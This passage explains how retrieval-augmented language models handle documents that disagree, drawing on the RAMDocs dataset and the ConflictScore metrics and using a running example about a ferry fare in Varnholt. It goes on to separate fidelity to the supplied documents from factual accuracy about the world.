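At 25% accuracy, this factor is 1, so the prediction should have no effect. At 0%, the models should rule out the predicted option. In both cases, they instead became more likely to choose it.

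### When conflicting passages are both right

Two passages can give different answers without either being false. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking when Michael Jordan was born. The basketball player was born in 1963 and a professor of the same name in 1956. A good answer gives both years and leaves out 1998, which comes from a false document.

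Wang and colleagues built RAMDocs, a dataset of 500 ambiguous questions with an average of 2.2 valid answers each. Each valid answer has one to three supporting documents, and a question can also have up to two documents with false information and up to two irrelevant ones. A false answer can therefore have more supporting documents than a true one, so a model can't reliably choose answers by counting documents. The best existing method they tested scored only 32.6% on exact match with Llama 3.3 70B.

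One method gives each document to a separate copy of the model, which answers from that document alone. Another copy combines the answers, and the first copies can then revise theirs after seeing the combined answer. This keeps a valid answer with only one supporting document from being lost among several documents about someone else. The method improved on earlier ones but left substantial room for improvement, especially when some answers had more supporting documents than others.

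Conflicts also arise when facts change over time or people disagree. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure whether an answer acknowledges such conflicts. Software divides the answer into individual claims, then labels every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. A claim is conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The paper defines two scores, both of which are better when lower:

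CS-C = conflicted claims / all claims

CS-R = average over claims of [contradicting documents / (supporting + contradicting documents)]

In the paper's example, four of six claims are conflicted, so CS-C is 0.67. The same answer would get a perfect score on an ordinary support check, because every claim has at least one supporting document.

Suppose the Varnholt assistant has both the blog and the ferry company's page. The claim "The fare is €4" is conflicted, and its CS-R is 0.5. If the assistant instead writes that the company lists bicycles as free but a blog gives a fare of €4, each page supports part of the claim. The method counts partial support, so this claim isn't conflicted.

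Liu and colleagues asked three models to write reports from documents that disagreed on 100 contested questions. About half of the claims in the reports were conflicted (51% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 53% for GPT-5.4 Nano and 54% for Qwen3-32B). Detailed instructions to hedge and attribute claims lowered GPT-5.4 Mini's figure by only about one point and raised Qwen3-32B's to 56%. The metric may partly explain these results. If the software splits a balanced sentence into "A reports X" and "B reports Y", it may count both as conflicted, even though the report presents both sides.

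ConflictScore also treats all documents as equally reliable. If the assistant correctly says that bicycles travel free and ignores the blog, the claim still counts as conflicted. A low score therefore doesn't show that an answer is accurate, although the conflicts ConflictScore identifies can help a model find mistakes. When Liu and colleagues showed four models the conflicts in their answers and asked them to try again, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test based on common misconceptions, rose by 1 to 4 percentage points. Some answers got worse, however. When asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, one model first gave the reference answer, that only importing and selling it are illegal. It then changed its answer because several documents said that chewing it was illegal too.

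### Fidelity to documents and accuracy about the world

For many tasks, people supply documents because they want answers based on them. If the visitor to Varnholt asks what fare the cycling blog gives, "€4" is the correct answer. A lawyer who asks what a contract says needs its actual terms, even if a court wouldn't enforce them. Summaries, translations and questions about a company's own policies also require fidelity, or representing the documents correctly.

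The visitor who asks how to cross the bridge this week and someone who asks whether a drug treats eczema both want factually correct answers. The documents are useful to them only if they help the model give one. An instruction to answer only from the documents would explain some of the errors in such cases, but not those in the SMeL Test, where the prompts told models to discard untrustworthy sources.

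To answer accurately, a model sometimes has to use a passage that contradicts its memory. For example, it may have learned that the Varnholt cycle lane is open, while the harbour notice correctly says that the lane is closed this week. A model that rejected every passage that contradicted its memory would reject the false health documents, but it would also reject the notice and send the visitor to a closed lane.

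Some tasks, such as writing a research report, require representing each source correctly and also saying which claims are well supported. Attribution helps, since "a cycling blog gives the fare as €4" is true even though the fare is wrong. But the visitor still needs to know whether to bring money, so the assistant should also check the ferry company's page.

An evaluator can check fidelity by comparing the answer with the documents, but checking accuracy requires an independent reference, which can itself be wrong or out of date. Liu and colleagues examined 50 cases in which their software disagreed with the reference labels and attributed 28 of them to incorrect or outdated labels. To check whether the bicycle fare is accurate, the evaluator would need the ferry company's current price list, because comparing the answer with the blog would only show whether the model had copied the fare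 correctly.
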